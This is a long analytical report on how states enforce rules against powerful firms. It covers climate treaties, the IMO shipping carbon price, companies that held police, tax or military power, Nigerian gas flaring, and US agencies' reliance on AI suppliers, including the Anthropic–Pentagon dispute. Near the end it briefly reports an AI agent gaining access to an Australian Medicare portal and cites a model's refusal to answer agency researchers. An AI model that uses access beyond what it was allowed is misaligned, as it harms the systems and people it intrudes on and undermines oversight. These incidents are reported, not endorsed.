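This method can estimate how much gas a region emits, but it doesn't identify the company responsible. The Chinese authorities still had to find the factories, enter them and shut them down, which nobody else could do inside China. They began a campaign of inspections and prosecutions, and measurements published in 2021 showed that emissions had fallen sharply. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although the measurements cannot separate its effect from that of publicity or of factories closing on their own.

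If the Chinese government had chosen to protect the producers, the emissions could have continued even as scientists published accurate estimates of them. China had agreed to the ban and had reasons to comply, but foreign governments could only press it to act.

### Kyoto and Canada's withdrawal

Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. The parties set up a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period and lost the right to sell permits to other countries.

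The penalty resembles the European rule on missing permits, but a country, unlike a European plant, could choose whether to stay in the market. It could negotiate a limit for the next period that was loose enough to absorb the 130 million tonnes, refuse a new limit, or leave the agreement.

Canada's emissions were far above its limit under the Kyoto Protocol. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw, arguing that staying would mean spending billions of dollars on foreign credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the compliance committee could have judged Canada's final figures. The protocol allowed any party to withdraw on a year's notice, so a country prepared to leave faced no expected penalty for emitting an extra tonne.

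The European Union had a related problem with the credits that its plants could use in place of permits. A United Nations board approved these credits for projects that cut emissions in poorer countries. Some applicants had claimed reductions that never took place, and some board members had not declared conflicts of interest. The European Commission had no authority over the board, but from 2013 it restricted which credits the European market would accept.

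### Agreements that countries do not want to leave

If nobody can force countries to comply with an agreement, the agreement has to make compliance in their interest. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose each of ten identical countries can make a cut that costs it $35 million and brings $10 million of benefit to every country, including itself. No country would make the cut alone. If all ten made it, each would receive $100 million of benefit and be $65 million better off.

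An agreement among all ten does not last, however. A country that left would still receive $90 million from the other nine countries' cuts and pay nothing, which is $25 million more than it gets by staying. The same reasoning applies to agreements with nine members down to five. With four members, each does better to stay. Each receives $40 million and pays $35 million, but if one left, the other three would receive only $30 million each for the same cost, so they would stop cutting and no country would gain anything.

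The four-country agreement produces $260 million of net benefit, compared with $650 million if all ten countries took part, and most of the $260 million goes to the six countries outside the agreement. If each cut brought every country $20 million instead of $10 million, the stable agreement would shrink to two members, because two would be enough to make cutting worthwhile. Barrett similarly concluded that self-enforcing agreements can attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little.

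### Trade penalties

Members can change these incentives by penalising outsiders. In the example, a country gains $25 million by staying out while the others make their cuts, so trade restrictions that cost it more than $25 million would give it a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and Barrett attributes much of its near-universal membership to these restrictions. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for carbon, a "climate club" whose members would charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members.

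The penalty for staying outside the club depends on how much trade its members control. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider $4 million, four members can impose a loss of only $16 million, and nobody joins. With seven members, the loss is $28 million, and the remaining three countries do better by joining. A club may therefore need several large economies at the start. Tariffs also raise prices for the members who impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry out the threat.

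Trade penalties also act on governments, and only indirectly on firms. China was already a member of the Montreal Protocol when factories there illegally made CFC-11. Other countries could have threatened China with trade penalties, but they would still have relied on Chinese officials to close the plants.

A more basic limitation is that anyone with a large market can use trade penalties for any purpose. A state with a monopoly of force can compel firms to obey a law, but where no such state exists, a country that opposes a carbon price can threaten the countries that support it.

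### The carbon price for shipping

In April 2025, 63 member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that governs shipping, backed a plan called the Net-Zero Framework. It would charge ships for emissions above a threshold and spend the money on rewards for cleaner ships and help for vulnerable countries. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework at the UN* puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

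The IMO has no police or tax collectors, so it would rely on the countries that register ships and the countries whose ports they visit. Ports are a plausible place to collect the charge, since a ship has to dock somewhere and an inspector can stop it from leaving. But a port government would have to be willing to detain a ship from a country that rejected the charge.

Member states met in October 2025 to adopt the plan. Beforehand, US cabinet members Marco Rubio and Sean Duffy warned that countries supporting it could face sanctions, tariffs, new port fees or visa restrictions on ships' crews. They also threatened sanctions against individual foreign officials. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

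Such threats can work even against a country that would benefit from the plan. One vote among more than a hundred is unlikely to decide the outcome, so a government gives up little by abstaining, whereas a tariff would hurt its exporters. It is hard to tell how many votes the threats changed, because Saudi Arabia and Russia, both large oil exporters, opposed the plan for their own reasons, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta had threatened to break with the rest of the European Union.

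A narrow victory might not have been enough, because countries that together register more than half of the world's shipping tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing. Liberia opposed the plan in 2025, and the United States later counted Liberia and Panama, both large ship registries, among its partners. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback at MEPC 84* (Schuler, 2026) describes two blocs of similar size, one for keeping the price on emissions and the other for reopening the negotiations.

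The shipping industry was not the main obstacle. Before the next round of talks, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework because they feared a patchwork of national and regional charges, though many had reservations about the details. An industry source told AFP that shipping companies doubted the IMO could manage money on this scale (*Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*, The Straits Times).

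In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework remained under consideration after the spring session, but a working group in November failed to agree on a text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), some delegations argued that the pollution treaty the framework would amend does not cover compulsory payments. The IMO then reassigned 4 December, the day reserved for an adoption vote, to further committee talks.

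*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 3 December that governments were about to delay the plan again and reopen its emissions targets and pricing rules, subject to approval at the next day's closing session. That would move the expected start from 2027 to 2029. The IMO's secretary-general explained in *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip to 2029* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) that any substantial change to the text has to circulate for six months before adoption, and that governments would then still have to write the rules for inspecting ships, certifying their emissions and handling the money.

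## Historical cases of firms that held police, tax or military power

Unlike the IMO, a state can create its own police force and tax office, but some states have left such work to private companies for long periods. Pennsylvania let mine owners hire police, the French crown let a company of financiers collect its taxes, and Britain let a trading company raise an army. Nigeria's government has done its own enforcement, but it owns part of the oil ventures it fines.

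Only the Nigerian case involves a charge on pollution. The other three show how well a state could apply its laws to a company that helped enforce them, and what the state needed before it could take back enforcement.

### Company police in Pennsylvania

In 1865 Pennsylvania allowed railroads to employ their own police, and a year later it extended this to mines and ironworks. The state had no police force at the time, and the main law officer in each county was an elected sheriff. Companies chose and paid the officers, and the governor commissioned them with police powers. Their badges were marked "coal and iron police".

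By 1900, when miners were forming unions across the state, the companies employed 5,000 of these officers, according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, a history project at the University of Maryland. The governor issued 4,512 commissions in 1902, the year of a long strike by anthracite miners. Officers guarded company property, but they also broke up strikes and evicted miners from their homes. *Coal and Iron Police*, a local history of the mining town of McIntyre, recounts that officers in some towns were accused of assault, kidnapping, rape and murder.

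The companies were subject to laws, including mine safety laws, but an officer had little reason to enforce them against the manager who paid him. A miner who wanted protection from the company had to turn to a distant sheriff.

The state kept the legal power to end this arrangement. In a 1926 opinion, *Coal & Iron Police*, Pennsylvania's Department of Justice pointed out that the governor could refuse any appointment and revoke any commission. It praised legislators for foreseeing the danger of police "chosen and paid by large coal companies for their own private purposes". But for decades, governors rarely used this power.

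After Pennsylvania created a state police force in 1905, it could send public officers instead of private police. But during the coal strike of 1922, critics accused the state police of working for the companies too, according to the website ExplorePAHistory. Gifford Pinchot, who became governor in 1923, set up an inquiry and withdrew or refused more than 3,600 private police commissions.

Pinchot's purge did not last. The state constitution barred him from serving two terms in a row, and he left office in 1927. In February 1929, officers employed by the Pittsburgh Coal Company beat a miner named John Barcoski to death, and a jury later acquitted them of first-degree murder. Governor John Fisher responded to public anger by restricting violence during arrests and limiting the display of weapons. Voters re-elected Pinchot in 1930, and he revoked all remaining commissions on 30 June 1931. Some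 company policing continued until federal labour laws curbed it later in the decade.

A governor could have ended the system with little more than a signature, but it lasted 65 years. The lack of a public force may explain the first forty years. After 1905 the obstacle was mainly political, since Fisher could have done in 1927 everything that Pinchot did in 1931.

### A private tax office in France

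The Ferme générale, or General Farm, was a company of financiers that leased the right to collect the French crown's indirect taxes, including those on salt, tobacco and goods in transit. Each lease usually lasted six years. The partners paid the crown a fixed sum and kept whatever they collected beyond that sum and their costs.

They also lent the crown money. In the 1770s, the company's sixty partners had each put up about 1.56 million livres, or more than 90 million in all. A king who dismissed the company would have had to repay them or find another lender.

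*From privatized to government‐administered tax collection* (White 2004) attributes the survival of tax farming to the crown's difficulty in monitoring employees and borrowing cheaply. The partners kept any surplus, so they had good reason to watch their own staff, and they bore the risk that revenue would fall. In return they earned high profits, which the crown might have kept had it been able to collect the taxes itself.

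The crown had earlier dealt harshly with individual tax farmers. Economic historian Noel Johnson describes the financier Feydeau, who fled the country in 1626 under pressure to advance more money, after which the king confiscated his assets. Such treatment cost the crown money, because bidders offered less for a lease when the king might not repay them. Between 1661 and 1683, a cartel of financiers combined the separate tax farms and made their contracts more secure. The crown then found it harder to mistreat the financiers, who lent it more.

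A tax collector that the crown could not easily punish was therefore partly an advantage to the crown. Tax collectors in the Ottoman Empire found it harder to organise, and neither they nor the sultan reliably kept their agreements during much of the eighteenth century.

The disadvantage was that the law applied weakly to the financiers. The crown had occasionally set up special courts to fine them for fraud, but the last, which sat in 1716 and 1717, collected far less than it imposed. By the 1780s the Farm employed around 20,000 armed guards and helped pay the judges of special tribunals that tried smugglers.

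In the late 1760s a man named Monnerat spent about twenty months in prison because the Farm had taken him for a smuggler, apparently by mistake. He sued for damages in a tax court, the Cour des aides, whose judges were willing to rule against the Farm. The king's council blocked the claim to protect a company whose money the crown relied on.

England had also used tax farmers but replaced them with salaried officials, taking over the customs in 1671 and the excise in 1683. *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) links this change to a dramatic improvement in English public finances, relative to both the old system and France. It suggests that a state could end its dependence on private collectors without a revolution. In 1780 the French finance minister Jacques Necker moved the drink taxes to a salaried agency, but the Farm kept customs, salt and tobacco.

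In July 1789 crowds burned the Farm's customs posts around Paris. The National Assembly abolished the salt tax in 1790 and the Farm itself in 1791. By then the Assembly had confiscated the Catholic Church's land and was issuing paper money backed by that land, so it no longer needed the partners' credit. A new public customs service hired many of the Farm's officers. In 1794 a revolutionary court sent 28 of the partners to the guillotine, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

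### The East India Company's army

In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the English East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company had defeated his forces the year before. It promised him a fixed annual tribute but stopped paying within a decade, and he had no army that could force the company to pay.

The British government wanted a share of the money too, and in 1767 the company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. Five years later the company was close to collapse and asked the government for help. Its military costs were high, Bengal had suffered a severe famine, and a banking crisis in London had cut off its credit.

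Parliament attached conditions to the rescue. In 1773 it lent the company £1.4 million, limited its dividends and passed the Regulating Act. The act put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta, and banned officials from accepting gifts. The directors in London had to show ministers their correspondence from India.

But the new court, unlike the company, had no soldiers. In a dispute that began in 1779, the court ordered the seizure of property belonging to the landholder of Cossijurah, in Bengal. The governor-general and council sent company troops, who arrested the sheriff's men before they could carry out the order. In 1781 Parliament removed tax collection and the council's official acts from the court's jurisdiction, rather than punishing the council.

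In 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other senior politicians, to direct the East India Company's political, military and tax decisions. The company's directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Four years later the directors objected to paying for royal regiments that the board wanted to send to India, and Parliament passed another act confirming that the company had to pay. The act also helped to put troops in India who owed their allegiance to the king.

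The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years or so, and each renewal left it with less to bargain with. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, and opened civil service posts to competitive examination in 1853.

The company's army, however, grew from a few thousand soldiers in the 1750s to between 150,000 and 260,000 in the early 1800s, by various estimates. In 1857 it commanded about 230,000 Indian soldiers. There were also about 45,000 European soldiers in India, many of them in royal regiments.

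In 1857 most of the East India Company's Bengal regiments mutinied or were disarmed by commanders who no longer trusted them. Britain suppressed the rebellion with royal troops, the company's European regiments, and Indian soldiers who stayed loyal, many from Punjab. In 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

Thousands of the East India Company's European troops protested against being transferred to the Crown without their consent, and about 10,000 chose to leave. Shareholders continued to receive the 10.5 percent dividend that Parliament had guaranteed in 1833, until the government bought them out in 1874.

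The company had never been able to threaten Parliament with force because its army was on another continent. Its directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London, within reach of British courts, and its charter depended on British law.

Britain recovered the powers it had granted the East India Company, but the Mughal state lost all its power. The Mughal emperor had delegated tax collection to the company, and his successors never got it back. In 1858 the British exiled the last of them to Burma.

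### Fining a business partner in Nigeria

Oil wells often also bring up gas. If there is no pipeline, companies may burn the gas at the site, which is called flaring. This wastes fuel, warms the climate and pollutes the air of nearby villages. Nigeria has tried to stop flaring since 1979. Its state oil company, NNPC, also owns 55 to 60 percent of the main joint ventures with foreign oil companies.

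The *Associated Gas Re-Injection Act* (1979) gave companies until 1980 to submit plans for using associated gas or pumping it back underground. From January 1984 they could not flare it without written permission from the petroleum minister. A company that broke this rule would forfeit its concession in the field concerned. However, the minister could allow flaring for a fee. Regulations that took effect in 1985 listed conditions for permission, such as a field's distance from a pipeline, but the last condition let the minister order production from a field that met none of the others.

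Forfeiture would have interrupted the government's own oil income, and Nigeria does not appear to have used it against a company for flaring. Ministers instead charged a fee, which rose from two kobo (a fiftieth of a naira) per thousand cubic feet in 1985 to ten naira in 1998. By 2011, ten naira was worth about six cents.

In August 2011 the minister raised the fee to $3.50, and the companies ignored it. *Oil firms shun gas flare penalty payment for 2012* (Daniel, 2012) reports that a government task force headed by Nuhu Ribadu, a former anti-corruption official, found no record that any of them had paid a flaring fee in 2012. The regulator had recorded $175 million in fees for the period under review but only $115 million in receipts. The central bank's statements showed $137 million in receipts, and the regulator could not explain the difference. On these figures, the regulator had collected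 between 66 and 78 percent of the fees, which were very low.

The task force calculated that the new rate would have raised $4.1 billion, compared with $177 million at the old rate. This estimate looks rough, because the new rate was about fifty times the old one but the new total is only 23 times the old total. The task force also warned of errors in the flaring records.

Courts also failed to stop the flaring. In November 2005 a federal judge ruled in *Gbemre v Shell* that flaring violated the rights of people in the Iwherekan community, and ordered Shell and NNPC to stop it there. The flaring continued while the companies appealed. The government that would have had to enforce the order owned NNPC.

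In 2018 the Nigerian government set a fee of $2 per thousand cubic feet of gas flared for companies producing at least 10,000 barrels of oil a day (Amos 2018, *Nigerian govt hikes gas flare penalty to $2 per 1000scf*). Smaller producers pay less. The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 then stopped companies from deducting fines from their taxable income or recovering them as costs, which made the fines a direct expense (Mondaq, *Putting Out The Flare*). If a joint venture could deduct a $2 fine from profits taxed at 85 percent, it would bear only 30 cents of the fine, and NNPC would pay more than half of that.

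On paper, the fee is now a substantial pollution tax. The spill agency, NOSDRA, estimated that flaring released 17.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. At $2 per thousand cubic feet, the fee comes to about $38 per tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with little more than $1 at six cents. These figures leave out methane and the harm to people living nearby.

It is much less clear how much of the fee the companies actually pay. The upstream regulator, NUPRC, counted 204 billion cubic feet of flared gas in 2025, up from 193 billion in 2024, according to Addeh's *Nigeria's Gas Output Rises 8%, Climbs by 198bn Scf Amid Elevated Flaring* (2026). Energy Worth Online's *Nigeria loses $1.1bn to gas flaring in 2025 as flared volume rises* reported that the spill agency counted 323 billion, on which companies would owe about 877 billion naira. For 2024, the World Bank's satellite estimate, which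 Energy in Africa gave as 6.5 billion cubic metres (about 230 billion cubic feet), fell between the two agencies' figures.

The figures for money collected also disagree, even though they all come from the upstream regulator. For 2025, *Gas flared* (Eboh, 2026) reported 269 billion naira, and *Licence Revocation Threat Not Enough To End Gas Flaring* (Izuora, 2026) reported 522 billion. For 2024, *Gas flared* reported 145 billion, and The Whistler's *Shell, Chevron, Others Paid N602bn As Gas Flaring Penalty* reported 391 billion. The table shows what share of the 2025 fees companies would have paid under each combination of figures if they all owed the $2 rate.

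| Gas flared in 2025 | Fees owed | Share paid if N269 billion was collected | Share paid if N522 billion was collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 billion cubic feet (upstream regulator) | N554 billion | 49% | 94% |
| 323 billion cubic feet (spill agency) | N877 billion | 31% | 60% |

Companies therefore paid an average of between $12 and $35 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The true shares may be higher than the table suggests, because smaller producers owe less. But a government that does not know whether it collected a third of a tax or nearly all of it will struggle to identify who has not paid.

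Premium Times' *Oil Companies Violate Nigerian Laws, Flare Gas, Face No Sanctions* (2026) describes other signs of weak enforcement. Its reporters spent three months visiting oil-producing communities and checking company disclosures against the rules. They found that flaring had risen at several sites after new regulations took effect in 2023. One operator admitted not complying with two major requirements, and the reporters knew of no sanction against it. Premium Times' *Nigeria Renews 2030 Gas Flaring Pledge Despite Enforcement, Methane Monitoring Gaps* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator acknowledged gaps in its ability to measure methane.

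The Nigerian state is a major polluter. The production company of NNPC, the state oil company, flared 42 billion cubic feet of gas in 2024, more than any other firm, according to *Nigeria's Gas Flaring Crisis in Numbers* (BudgIT, 2026). The World Bank attributed 60 percent of the country's flaring that year to NNPC and a group of smaller, mostly Nigerian companies, according to *Nigeria’s gas flaring surges 12% despite oil growth* (The Guardian, Nigeria). When a state company pays a fine to the state, the money stays in public hands, so its managers will feel the cost only if the government holds them to a budget.

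Co-ownership and weak enforcement may not be the main reasons for the flaring. The World Bank puts much of the blame on missing pipelines and ageing gas plants, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria, 8 others account for 83% of global gas flaring* (2026). Nigeria once flared about 90 percent of its gas and now flares about 7 percent. Most of the recent decline in volume came in the first fifteen years of this century, when the fee was only a few cents, so the fee can't have caused it. A more likely cause is the liquefied gas export terminal that opened in 1999 and gave companies somewhere to sell their gas.

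Flaring rose by about 8 percent in 2025, in line with oil production, and then fell by over 8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Addeh (2026), in *Nigeria’s Q1 Gas Production Rises Marginally to 687bscf, Flaring Drops 8%*.

In Kazakhstan, too, the state oil company owns shares in large ventures with foreign firms. The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) attributes an 87 percent fall in Kazakh flaring since 2012 to sustained regulatory pressure, government commitment and investment in infrastructure. This suggests that a government can regulate its own business partners strictly, but the report does not separate the effect of regulation from that of the new infrastructure, so it is uncertain how much regulation achieved by itself.

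### How states recovered the power

When Pennsylvania, France and Britain took away their companies' powers, each could already replace what its company supplied. Pennsylvania had its state police, Britain had royal regiments in India, and France's National Assembly had church land to borrow against. In the withdrawal model, each replacement reduced W, the state's loss if the company stopped cooperating. The French case fits best, because the Farm had survived decades of criticism and then disappeared within two years of the Assembly finding other money. But the Revolution changed so much else that money can't be the whole explanation.

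A replacement was not enough by itself to end a firm's powers. Pennsylvania had a replacement for its company police for 26 years, but abolished them only after voters elected a governor who opposed them. The people the East India Company taxed had no vote in Britain, and Parliament intervened mainly when the company threatened to become a financial or military burden. Residents of the Niger Delta can vote, but they are a small part of Nigeria's population, and the national government has long relied on oil income.

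It also helped that the companies' powers could expire or be revoked. The governor could revoke a police commission at any time, the Farm's lease lasted six years, and the East India Company's charter lasted about twenty. Because the charter expired, Parliament could reduce the company's privileges by declining to renew them, without seizing anything. An expiry date guarantees little, though, since the French crown repeatedly renewed the Farm's lease in return for credit.

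Finally, these companies relied on people, who could change employers. French customs guards kept guarding the border for the revolutionary government, and most of the East India Company's surviving regiments went on to serve the Crown. A government could therefore take over an existing organisation instead of building a new one, an advantage it might lose if AI systems replaced such staff. The same independence made staff unreliable, and many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857.

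These recoveries are weak evidence about how often states recover. They are well documented partly because the states survived to keep the records, and a state that loses to a contractor may disappear. In 1447 the citizens of Milan set up a republic and hired the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza to defend it. He changed sides, besieged the city and became its duke in 1450. A sample with more cases like Milan and the Mughal emperors would show states recovering much less often.

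## How far governments now depend on AI companies to enforce the law

In the United States, AI companies and the contractors that build on their models now supply software to tax investigators, police, immigration officers and the armed forces. Officials still make the formal decisions in nearly all of this work, but it is less clear how well they could manage without a particular supplier. The Pentagon provided some evidence in 2026, when it ordered its staff to stop using one company's AI and took more than seven months to phase it out.

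### What the enforcers use

Pollution programmes still rely mainly on meters, stack monitors and inspectors, which AI companies don't control. A government that wanted to charge for harm that AI systems do online would find the harm more difficult to measure, because the company running a system usually holds the best record of what it did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this from OpenAI on 10 September. A company that owed a large charge for each intrusion would have a reason not to report it.

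Tax administration depends more on outside software. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used Palantir, a company that builds data-analysis systems for governments. In 2018 its criminal investigators signed a seven-year contract with Palantir worth up to $99 million. WIRED reported in 2026 that the IRS had also hired the company to improve a tool that identifies promising cases for audit and collection. In late 2025 the IRS began introducing AI agents from Salesforce in its legal and appeals offices, and Salesforce said staff would still make the final decisions. IRS staff also decide whom to audit, but a tool that ranks cases can change the detection probability, π, if examiners never open the files it ranks near the bottom.

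Some court staff use ordinary commercial chatbots. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors after members of their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to help prepare them. Both judges had issued the orders under their own names, so a judge's signature does not always mean that the order was carefully checked.

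Axon, which makes cameras and Tasers, sells police forces a program that drafts reports from body-camera audio. Axon launched it in 2024 using an OpenAI model, and officers have to review and sign each report. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed in 2025 to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system that helps the agency's staff choose people to deport and track their cases, though officers still make the arrests.

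The armed forces, the last resort for enforcing a court order, seem to depend on AI companies the most. The Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC investigation republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage. They passed the data to Anthropic's model Claude and other large language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used the results in one-page briefs for their commanders.

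Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That can be true even if a commander sees only the targets that software suggested. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a general platform where its staff can use several companies' models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov.

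### The uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's later quarrel with the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

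Military users had a version of Claude called Claude Gov and looser terms than commercial customers. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI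 services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

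Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic on classified systems. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

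Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were "very close", but they did not reach an agreement.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The two courts reached opposite results.

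| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
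| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But she found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim in court. Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

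The appeals court had already shown more deference to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI in wartime. In September it upheld the designation, finding that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of what Anthropic had said in public.

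The D.C. Circuit majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required a hostile motive under this statute too.

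The first incident looks weaker in Lin's account, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic fixed the problem. But the majority's argument doesn't depend on that incident alone. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, in the majority's view, Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain the Pentagon even if the company had no later access to the model. This seems technically right, because a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain requests doesn't need to disable anything afterwards.

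### Seven months to remove one model

On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

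Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August, although Mondaq gives the Pentagon's final deadline as 30 September. On 5 October, 220 days after his announcement, the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had used Claude in military operations against Iran until the week before. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said such systems are "not just plug and play". Claude was hard to remove because Palantir had built it deeply into Maven.

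Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury, which includes the IRS, announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and its staff had lost access by the end of the week. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, told staff to remove Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block it. If an agency can drop a supplier in a week without harming its own work, it has little reason to fear taxing that supplier.

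Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and the installed models kept running, so the Pentagon's experience doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had withdrawn. The disruption could be much worse if a supplier hosted its model on its own servers and cut off access overnight. But the Pentagon had reason to delay because it was fighting a war, and it might have removed Claude sooner in peacetime.

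### The position now

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

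In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on Pentagon contracts, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic is "definitely" a supply chain risk. When an interviewer asked whether the Pentagon uses Claude, he said it doesn't use it for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange). This denial is narrower than the October statement that all use had stopped. Other parts of the government had meanwhile become interested in Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

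### Did the supplier limit the state, or the state punish the supplier?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan properly if a vendor it relies on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. In November, Michael added the practical point that weapons developers are a large part of the Pentagon's supply chain, and Anthropic's terms stop them from using Claude to develop weapons.

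Some evidence supports this reading. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered to grant exceptions to their two bans if officials called during an operation. Having to call would constrain an officer with only minutes to act. But the constraint was only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so the military could have broken the terms without the company knowing.

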